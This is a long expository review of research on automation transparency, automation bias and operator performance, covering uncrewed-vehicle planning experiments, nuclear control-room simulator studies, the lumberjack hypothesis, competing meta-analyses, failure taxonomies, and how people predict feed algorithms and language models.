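| Average | No labels, low transparency | No labels, high transparency | Labels, low transparency | Labels, high transparency |
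|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per right decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

Higher transparency significantly changed every measure in the table except correct rejections. The changes were all improvements, except perhaps the stronger tendency to agree with the Recommender. Students without labels made the right choice on about 82% of missions with low transparency and 87% with high transparency. The same students had been right on 84% of the practice missions they did without any aid. The practice was short, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Recommender was of little use to them until they could see its calculations.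 Even with high transparency, they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong advice.

The confidence labels made no significant difference overall, although students clearly used them. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". They also accepted less of the right advice when it was labelled "somewhat confident", which roughly offset the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice. High transparency did not significantly change this pattern. The 64% figure is imprecise because each student saw only ten highly confident errors. These are the errors an operator most needs to catch. An aid that leaves a storm out of its calculation may well report high confidence, because the storm can't affect the result.

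Pilots in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter did benefit from a confidence display when an aid gave them wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting all such advice was a good strategy. Some pilots reported doing this, so they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right. In the 2024 experiment, low-confidence advice was still right 60% of the time, so students could not rely on the label alone to decide whether to accept it.

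### Does transparency ever help people catch errors?

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six of the group's experiments on the task. On average, transparency increased hits, sensitivity and the tendency to agree, but did not significantly increase correct rejections, which is consistent with the earlier result for wrong advice. The two newest experiments showed no significant gain in sensitivity when analyzed separately.

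Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarize a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to tell it from right advice.

The reliability of the aid may also matter. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was right on either 65% or 90% of missions. People with the less reliable aid tended to reject its correct advice too often, and more detail about its calculations eliminated this problem. The same detail did not stop people with the more reliable aid from accepting its occasional mistakes. This is discouraging because designers normally try to make an aid as reliable as they can, which leaves operators fewer errors to learn from.

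The best evidence that reasons can help comes from a different task. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route, and complacency meant accepting a wrong recommendation. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Some saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change, while others also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and were less complacent.

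A third group saw the reason and the time of the report it was based on, and complacency rose again. The time was ambiguous, since an operator can't tell from an hour-old report of fog whether the fog is still there. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency. These participants rejected more recommendations than those in the first experiment, regardless of what they saw of its reasoning.

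Reasons may help people catch errors when they provide a fact that people lack and can check. Wright's participants also received messages from a commander about activity in the area, so they could check the stated reasons against those messages. In the Western Australian task, the map already contains everything the operator needs to choose correctly, and the bar graphs mainly save the operator arithmetic. This interpretation fits both sets of results, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

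### Why people accept wrong advice they could have checked

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. One explanation for the vehicle results is that operators find the system's reasons reassuring. A neat graph makes the advice look carefully worked out, whether or not the calculation is right. If this explanation is correct, operators will accept more advice, both right and wrong.

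Another explanation is that people don't read the reasons closely. Gegoff and colleagues suggest this about the more reliable aid, since people have less to gain from checking advice that is nearly always right. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found some support for this when they let people choose whether to see the fuller reasons. People opened them on only 41% of missions, even though doing so carried no penalty. In the two experiments, 16% and 24% of participants never opened them.

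*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) directly measured whether people checked an aid's advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. With greater transparency, they used the calculator less and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because people made equally good decisions with less effort. That is true if the display really replaces the calculation. But less calculator use could also mean that operators have stopped checking, which would leave them poorly prepared for an error that the display doesn't reveal. Tracking people's eyes as they use the display could help separate these explanations.

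The way the display shows errors may be part of the problem. When the Recommender fails to account for a storm, the only sign on the graph is a missing symbol. The operator has to compare the graph with the map to notice it, and it is easy to overlook, as it was for Sarter and Woods's pilots. A display that listed every relevant condition and marked each one "counted" or "not counted" might work better, but the software would first have to detect the condition it had missed.

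A stronger tendency to agree can also be sensible. When three-quarters of the advice is right and all mistakes are equally bad, people choose correctly most often if they accept the advice when in doubt. For students with the sensitivity seen in 2024 under high transparency, the best bias is about −0.50 by the standard formula. Their actual average was −0.40, so they were still slightly too reluctant to agree. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports a similar benefit in a simplified ship collision-avoidance task. Telling people beforehand which information the aid used made them follow it more, which improved their performance.

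When accepting wrong advice would do more harm than rejecting right advice, an operator should demand more evidence before agreeing, even if that means fewer right choices overall. For example, rejecting right advice may mean that a slightly slower vehicle arrives, while accepting wrong advice could mean losing a vehicle or leaving someone without help. Researchers who report only overall accuracy would score the more cautious operator as worse.

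Most of these participants were students. Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise reduces the effect of wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Because this error rate is unusually high, the figures don't measure how often radiologists are misled in hospitals.

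### Remedies that researchers have tried

Operators could be allowed to ask for the reasons behind advice, since people may read more carefully what they have chosen to see. In two 2025 experiments with 73 and 88 students, Tatasciore and colleagues found that this option did not improve accuracy compared with always or never showing the reasons. In the experiment that measured perceived difficulty, students asked for the reasons more often on missions they thought were hard, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. People who don't realize that a mission is difficult may therefore not think to ask.

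Another idea is to give people the information without a recommendation, so that they have to think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate (94% against 93%), which suggests they examined it a little more closely. But this gain was smaller than the loss in choosing the right vehicle, which they did on 85% of missions, compared with 89% with a recommendation. They also took longer to choose.

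Reminders to be careful have not helped either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever people's level of trust was inappropriate, they saw a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message gave no specifics about what to look for, and it did not make their decisions more accurate, with or without high transparency.

The evidence is mixed on whether raising the stakes helps people catch wrong advice. Loft and colleagues found that people rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more, but they also checked more and reported a higher workload. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of financial penalty in the first of their 2025 experiments and found no effect on accuracy. Designers usually can't control how much is at stake, though they could make the stakes more visible on the screen.

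A more promising approach is to have people make their own judgment before they see the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were less easily misled. Judging first gives people something to compare with the recommendation, so they can look more closely where the two differ. It also takes time. In the practice missions of the 2024 experiment, students took about 14 seconds to reach a right decision unaided and 11 seconds with the Recommender and its calculations. An operator could reserve the method for decisions where accepting wrong advice would do the most damage.

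Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also addresses automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it covers comparable civilian tools, such as software for dispatching ambulances. Under the version adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, so providers need to check which timetable is in force. Awareness alone is unlikely to prevent the bias, since the students in the 2024 experiment knew that the Recommender made mistakes and saw feedback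 after every mission.

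## Nuclear control rooms: transparency for licensed operators

Most participants in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments were students who had just learned a simplified task. Nuclear plant operators are licensed, work in crews and know the plant well. A display that helps a student may show these operators nothing new, or it may help them more because they know how to use the information.

Evidence from licensed operators is scarce. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical work, only one of which came from nuclear power. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, followed its first three experiments on operator performance with one that used formerly licensed operators, to see whether the findings applied more generally.

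Much of the nuclear evidence comes from a laboratory in Halden, Norway, run by IFE. The institute has three full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant instead of a single task. Professional crews operate the simulated plants while researchers in a gallery control the scenarios and evaluate performance.

Skraaning and colleagues note that operations and maintenance are the largest cost at many US plants, and that the industry sees automation as a way to reduce that cost. Some new systems diagnose faults and recommend actions. Others put the plant's written procedures on a computer that tracks which step the operator is on and does the calculations.

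### Showing what local devices are doing

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed the automation that works on individual plant components. This automation consists of five kinds of device, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) define in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

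| Device | What it does | What an operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action in a safety-critical situation | A valve ignores a command to open |
| Controller | Regulates a value such as power, temperature or pressure | A pump speeds up by itself |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating range | Power falls although nobody reduced it |
| Protection | Keeps a value from passing a safety-critical limit | The reactor shuts down |
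| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a set order | Several pumps start one after another |

A plant is hard to interpret when the display does not show what its automatic devices are doing. If a valve ignores a command, the operator may suspect a jammed valve or a broken signal and send someone to look. If the display shows that an interlock is active, the operator can see the cause at once. A controller can also hide a small leak by pumping in more water, as Bainbridge warned. The operator is more likely to notice the leak if the display shows that the controller is working harder than usual.

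Both experiments appeared to confirm that this kind of transparency improves performance. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that it may be a powerful way to offset the harm that hidden automation does at this level. Such displays mostly show physical state, such as which interlock is active, so the evidence that transparency helps licensed crews is strongest for displays of fairly simple facts about the machine.

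### When automation carries out the procedure

In the third experiment, automation controlled plant operations and carried out the procedures itself, and separate displays represented it as an agent. The benefits did not reappear. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) summarizes the paper as finding that, as the automation became more capable, disclosure was associated with worse performance but better-calibrated trust.

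The third experiment appears to be one from 2009 that Jamieson and Skraaning describe. In it, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring. The operators helped when something failed. They were not used to automation that actively controlled the whole plant.

Several differences could explain why the displays helped in one case and not the other. A message about a valve can appear next to the valve, where the operator is already looking, while a separate display makes the operator look away from the process. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results varied with how far designers had integrated the extra information into the main displays.

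"Interlock active" explains something the operator has just seen, whereas "Step 14 in progress" describes the agent's plan. The operator still has to work out whether step 14 is right for the plant's present condition, which takes more knowledge and time than reading the message.

The crew's job also changed from running the plant to mostly watching an agent, so operators had less reason to consult information about each device. The monitoring difficulties Bainbridge described also apply to the agent's display.

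All these things changed together, so the experiments can't show which of them mattered. The 2009 study also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. A cleaner test would keep the same automated procedure and move its messages from the separate display into the process displays. Until someone runs that test, Skraaning and Jamieson seem right that developers should not assume a principle that works for valves and pumps also works for agents. Their advice applies to robots and military planning aids, which account for much of the enthusiasm for transparency.

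### The lumberjack hypothesis

The third experiment also raises the question of how much designers should automate. According to the "lumberjack" hypothesis, more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) illustrates degrees of automation with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At the low end, the aid shows all nearby aircraft. A more automated version shows only the most threatening one, and an even more automated version offers a choice such as "climb or turn left". At the high end, the aid decides that the pilot should climb, and may carry out the maneuver.

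Two mechanisms could produce the effect. People look less at a process that automation is handling, and they remember less about actions they did not choose.

Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated NASA robotic arm. Some participants steered the arm by hand, some followed an orange guidance line, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After six trials with correct guidance, the system received wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The warning about nearby hazards also failed. Participants using the autopilot had been the fastest and most accurate on the ordinary trials, but they did worst on the last one. Those who followed the line themselves got part of the autopilot's benefit on the ordinary trials, and their performance suffered much less when the guidance failed.

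The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Wickens and three coauthors published in 2014. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, and treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

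τ = (C − D) / √(A × P)

C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and P is the number not tied on performance. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and only the highest gives significantly better performance than the others. Then C is 2, D is 0, A is 3 and P is 2, so τ is 2/√6, or 0.82. A τ of 1 means that performance always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

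| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three averages were statistically significant, and the last was just short of significance. Failures seemed to do the most harm when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Six experiments included this shift, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, so the average of −0.90 for that measure is uncertain.

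The meta-analysis is good evidence for the direction of the effects but poor evidence for their size. A tiny but statistically significant difference counts as much as a huge one, and a large difference in a small experiment may count as a tie. Students took part in all but four of the experiments.

### The hypothesis in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis by reanalyzing an older Halden experiment, apparently from 2002, in which expert operators did realistic work in a full-scope simulator. A computerized procedure system helped the operators test the plant's pressure relief system at three degrees of automation, with a manual condition for comparison. The "failure" was a valve that did not close.

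| Measure | Effect of more automation | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | None significant | No |
| Task performance | None significant | No |
| Workload | None significant | No |
| Situation awareness | Better (p = 0.05) | No, the reverse |
| Operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" | Worse | Yes |

The awareness result was borderline significant, and its effect size may be smaller than the 0.30 reported in the 2018 slides. The formula that reproduces the slides' other two effect sizes gives about 0.11 for this one.

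Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object in a published reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. Similarly, we would learn little about how drivers respond to wrong directions from a navigation app by studying how they deal with a flat tire while the app is working. A more automated procedure system might well help a crew deal with a bad valve.

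Wickens and colleagues make four further criticisms:

- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure, which is the comparison that the hypothesis is about.
- The awareness questionnaire asked how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings supported the hypothesis, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
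- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

The objection about the valve seems decisive on the hypothesis itself, since the experiment can't refute a claim about failing automation if the automation didn't fail. The experiment does give some evidence on another question of practical importance, whether automating procedures leaves crews less able to handle faults in the plant. There was no sign of this, though a sample of this size can't rule it out. The operators' ratings are weaker evidence than their performance would be, since people can feel out of the loop and still act correctly.

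Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe other studies that help explain their skepticism. In a 2002 experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on workload, awareness, or how well participants performed after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the system. In the 2009 experiment, plant experts looked for moments when crews had lost track of what the highly automated plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases, but closer analysis did not show the expected loss of performance.

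Jamieson and Skraaning's most awkward finding for the hypothesis is that they could not measure the level of automation consistently. Plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment as having a high or low level of automation. The two researchers tried to reproduce those judgments from the number and duration of automatic actions and manual steps, but different formulas gave different answers, and they could justify almost any classification. Laboratory researchers can add one automated function and hold everything else constant, but in a plant the work changes with the automation, so "more automation" may not describe a single quantity that designers can adjust. Jamieson and Skraaning attribute their doubts about such models to twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

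A fair test would use licensed crews and make the procedure system itself go wrong, for instance by marking a step complete when the plant has not met its conditions. It would also need several degrees of automation, a measure of routine performance, and many more than eight crews. Finding enough crews would probably be hardest, because licensed crews are few and busy.

### Does transparency soften the fall?

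Wickens believes that transparency could make automation failures less harmful without giving up the benefits of automation, which he calls a possible "free lunch". The evidence in his 2021 talk comes from 48 people with air traffic control experience, who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of always being right, the aid recommended a maneuver that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. The half of the participants who had an extra display showing the traffic from the side handled this first failure much better than the others, and had better situation awareness throughout.

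The side view showed altitudes, which are hard to picture on an ordinary radar screen that shows the airspace from above, but it did not explain how the aid had reached its recommendation. Wickens counts this as transparency because altitude is part of the raw data that the aid works on. The display let controllers check the advice against the actual situation, as the commander's messages did for Wright's participants. A display of the aid's reasoning might not have helped as much, but the experiment did not test one.

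### Why reviews of transparency disagree

Researchers have reviewed the experiments in several ways and reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021. They screened 1,575 papers, read 59 in full and kept 17, more than half of them military. They recorded whether each measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. Overall, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied between tasks and types of agent, and the review did not calculate an average effect.

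*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is a larger analysis that aimed to quantify the benefits of transparency so that modelers could use the numbers to predict human performance. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in it and describes its statistical claims about performance, workload, trust and awareness as partial.

Rajabiyazdi reaches the most skeptical conclusion, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. The work started from 46 eligible randomized experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. To avoid comparing unlike experiments, Rajabiyazdi separated those that disclosed one extra type of information from those that disclosed several. One of the resulting analyses, which covered ten studies, does not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average.

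That is different from showing that transparency has no effect. The analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and it weights each result *d* (the gain in standard deviations) accordingly:

average effect = Σ(w × d) / Σw, where w = 1 / (v + b)

Here *v* is the variance that measures uncertainty in one study's result, and *b* is the variance of the true effects across studies. Suppose ten studies have an average gain of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.18, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.05 to 0.65, so the average gain is not significant. The effect of a new display would probably fall in a much wider range, from about −0.9 to 1.5. This range matters more than the average to a plant choosing a particular display, because some displays would help a great deal and others would do harm.

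The reviews differ partly because they include different experiments. Rajabiyazdi used strict rules and had ten studies for this comparison, while Sargent and colleagues accepted many more. "Transparency" also means different things in different experiments. Skraaning and colleagues found that even displays based on the same three-level model differed in which information they included at each level.

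A review's conclusions also depend on which outcome it uses. Van de Merwe and colleagues considered awareness, workload and performance, and a display can easily improve one without the others. Average performance also combines trials where the automation was right with trials where it was wrong. A review of the 2024 vehicle-planning experiment would find a benefit in the overall score but none in the trials with wrong advice. Researchers interested in off-nominal conditions need the result from the wrong-advice trials, but many experiments include too few failures to estimate it.

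Neither side's figures are final. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, or pooled the data on trust, workload and awareness. If unpublished experiments mostly found nothing, the true average is lower than the published one. The disagreement also partly follows research groups. Wickens helped develop the lumberjack hypothesis and coauthored the larger meta-analysis, while Rajabiyazdi's mentors included Jamieson. On present evidence, it is reasonable to expect some displays to help with some tasks, but not to expect a gain merely because a display reveals more.

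Two later reviews help explain the inconsistency, although neither settles the size of the effect. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. It proposes a framework for displays that adjust what they explain to the operator's condition. The findings suggest where transparency is most needed, but the review does not estimate how much such displays would help.

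*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, so results from one control room or vehicle may transfer poorly to another. Awareness was only moderately associated with performance. If the correlation were 0.4, for example, and entirely causal, a display that raised awareness by half a standard deviation would raise performance by only a fifth of one, so a review could find a clear gain in awareness but no detectable gain in performance.

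### Choosing which failures to test

The dispute over the valve is about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions about how people respond. They propose a taxonomy, which Skraaning (2024) sets out in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*. The last column of this table adds illustrative tests of a computerized procedure system.

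| Category | What goes wrong | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation's own software, hardware, logic or power supply | The system freezes, or marks an unfinished step as complete |
| Systemic failure | The way the automation works with its sensors, the plant or other automation | A bad sensor sends the system down the wrong branch of the procedure |
| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The design hides activity, misleads operators or blocks actions they need | The system locks a valve that the crew has to open |
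| Human or organizational slip or misconception | Setup, training, teamwork or the operator's mental model | The crew wrongly believes that the system is watching a tank |

A narrow definition covers only the first row. It would miss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents because, as Skraaning notes, the automation worked as its designers intended. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fatal Turkish Airlines flight on which the autothrottle wrongly entered its landing mode and reduced power while the autopilot was still flying the aircraft.

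Under the taxonomy, the stuck valve at Halden could count as part of a systemic failure if the procedure system had not detected it and had continued toward its usual goals. If the system had detected the fault and helped the crew respond, the automation would not have failed. Researchers therefore have to describe what the automation detected and did, as well as which component broke.

These distinctions also matter for transparency, because operators need different information for different failures. If a sensor is wrong, a display of the system's inputs may reveal the error if operators have another reading to compare it with. If two automatic systems are working against each other, operators need to see each system's goal. If the procedure system's software is faulty, the progress it displays may also be wrong, and adding detail could make the error more convincing. An experiment that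 uses only one of these failures can't show that a display helps with failures in general. Researchers should test several kinds and report the results for each separately.

The categories overlap, and the 737 MAX accidents belong in both the second row and the third. Van Paassen and colleagues propose sorting failures by mechanism instead, for example separating a device that breaks from one that works as built in a situation its designers didn't foresee. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface conveys, both when the automation fails and when it performs as designed. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* argues more modestly that the taxonomy may do little to prevent failures but could help testers find hazards. That is probably the taxonomy's best use, since a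 tester can check whether anyone has tried each item on the list.

Researchers at Halden have planned new experiments on systemic failures. In Skraaning's example, automation keeps operating toward its goals without registering a fault in the plant, masks the fault from the operator, and works against other automatic systems. The researchers want to measure how such failures affect operators and which kinds of support help. Operators will take part one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor. Testing them individually makes it easier to recruit enough operators, but it leaves out the colleague who might notice what an operator missed in a real control room.

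## Predicting feed algorithms and language models

Licensed reactor operators spend years learning how their plant works, but people who use a social media feed have to learn about its ranking algorithm mostly by watching what it shows them, because platforms rarely explain it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have billions of parameters that no user could follow. People can still predict what some of these complex systems will do. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a language model that labels posts as political or not. Most people could guess its answers because they would label the posts the same way.

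### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm, however complicated, if and only if it meets three conditions. Each condition supports one step in forming a mental model: noticing what the algorithm responds to, combining these observations into one idea, and applying that idea to a new case.

| Condition | Meaning | An algorithm that failed only this condition |
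|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept readily comes to mind | Puts posts with the most first-person pronouns first |
| Compact | People can treat it as a single concept | Puts well-written or badly written posts first, depending on how many likes a post has |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept alike | Puts posts with the most likes first, but swaps some at random |

What counts as a single concept can differ between people. A filter that applies US hate-speech law might count as one for a First Amendment expert but not for anyone else.

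The researchers tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, assigning each person one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants saw political posts from Twitter/X, with the date and the numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. They studied a ranked feed for at least a minute, with no information about the algorithm. They then practiced on ten pairs of new posts, choosing which post the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. The test used another 30 pairs, without feedback.

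Participants chose correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, but averaged 54% for the other 20, barely better than guessing. Even for the least predictable of the five, participants were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the 20.

### Counting pronouns and judging writing

The pronoun algorithm simply ranks posts with more first-person pronouns higher. For example, "I told my senator we need this bill" has three and ranks above "Senate passes budget after long debate", which has none. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it by counting, but participants who had to discover it scored no more than about 60%. They were paying attention to other features. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, replies, retweets and views, 44% thought that it used them.

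Another algorithm used the language model GPT-4o to score each post's writing from 0 to 1. The instructions described good writing as well reasoned and clear, without excessive length or jargon. Nobody could trace how the model produces a score of 0.7, yet participants predicted this ranking about 80% of the time or better. If one post makes an argument in full sentences and the other is a string of insults, the model will probably give the higher score to the post that a reader would consider better written.

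But few of these participants described the rule exactly. Ranking posts from least to most toxic language would have given the same answer for 85% of pairs, so someone who believed that the algorithm ranked toxic posts lower could do well with the wrong mental model.

### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

The experiment supports the claim that the three conditions are sufficient, but part of that claim is true almost by definition. An algorithm counts as aligned if a person who applies the concept gets the same results, so anyone who has the right concept should predict well. Participants whose description fully matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time. Finding the concept was harder, and even when all three conditions held, only 125 of roughly 250 people gave a description that matched closely or completely.

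The test pairs were also easy because each had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. People would presumably do worse on two posts with similar writing scores, such as 0.7 and 0.8.

The evidence that all three conditions are necessary is weaker. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One reached 87% by putting shorter posts first, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

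An earlier version of the experiment had challenged the theory more directly. People predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers found that participants were using other features that happened to correlate with the ranking. Accuracy fell in a second study with posts chosen to remove those correlations, which supports this explanation. Such shortcuts work only while the correlation holds, so they may fail on unusual inputs.

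The researchers dropped the likes-and-views ranking from the final experiment, partly because of the correlations and partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case. That was reasonable, but it left out an algorithm known to be a problem for the theory. The researchers also decided for themselves whether each algorithm met each condition, yes or no, although they acknowledge that all three conditions are matters of degree.

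Designers can also make a concept available to people by explaining it. One sentence telling people to count pronouns would probably have made that algorithm easy to predict. The experiment gave participants no explanations, so it measured what they discovered by themselves. An explanation would help less with a formula that combines many unrelated factors, as Popowski and colleagues think many platforms' algorithms do. They did not test personalized feeds or algorithms that change over time.

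### What one answer suggests about the next

Each participant in the feed experiment saw dozens of examples of one narrow task. A language model can do thousands of tasks, so users have to infer from a few answers what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called this process the "human generalization function", meaning how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether it will answer another correctly.

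People rely on these beliefs when deciding what to use a model for, so a more capable model can produce more errors in use if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows A's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The same user assumes that B can do all mathematics, gives it ten questions of each kind, and gets 10 wrong answers out of 30.

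Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. People estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they changed nothing, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change. They then trained a small language model to predict people's revisions and used it in place of people to evaluate eight larger models. The score for each question was

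score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the belief that the model will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. An α of 1 suits someone who will use the model when they are more than 50% sure it will be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure.

GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569 on a scale with a maximum of 1. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, but the best was only 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.013 between simulated users is weak evidence for it.

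These results are now mostly of historical interest. In one example, Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which today's leading models would seldom do. But people still have to generalize from what they have seen. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that beliefs about a model's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether people delegated work to it, and that these beliefs carried over unevenly from one task to another. An early mistake could therefore discourage people from using a model for something it does well.

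### Expecting a model to choose as people do

Many decisions that people might hand to an AI agent, such as how much risk to take with their savings, have no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) had people make choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy.

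In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed the person's own choice, so cautious people expected a more cautious model. The researchers describe both errors with one formula:

expected choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × bias

The bias is GPT-4o's choice minus the average human choice. Someone with accurate expectations has a ρ of 0 and an *r* of 1. A higher ρ means people project more of their own preferences onto the model, and a lower *r* means they notice less of its bias.

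Suppose the average person would invest $50 out of $100 and the model would invest $80, a bias of $30. With a ρ of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.3, someone who would personally invest $70 expects the model to invest 28 + 30 + 9 = $67. Someone who would invest $20 expects it to invest $47. The cautious person's prediction is further from the actual $80, and that person has more to lose by delegating.

People with more experience with generative AI did not predict more accurately. This differs from the feed experiment, where participants practiced with immediate feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for financial advice rarely finds out what it would have chosen in a different case.

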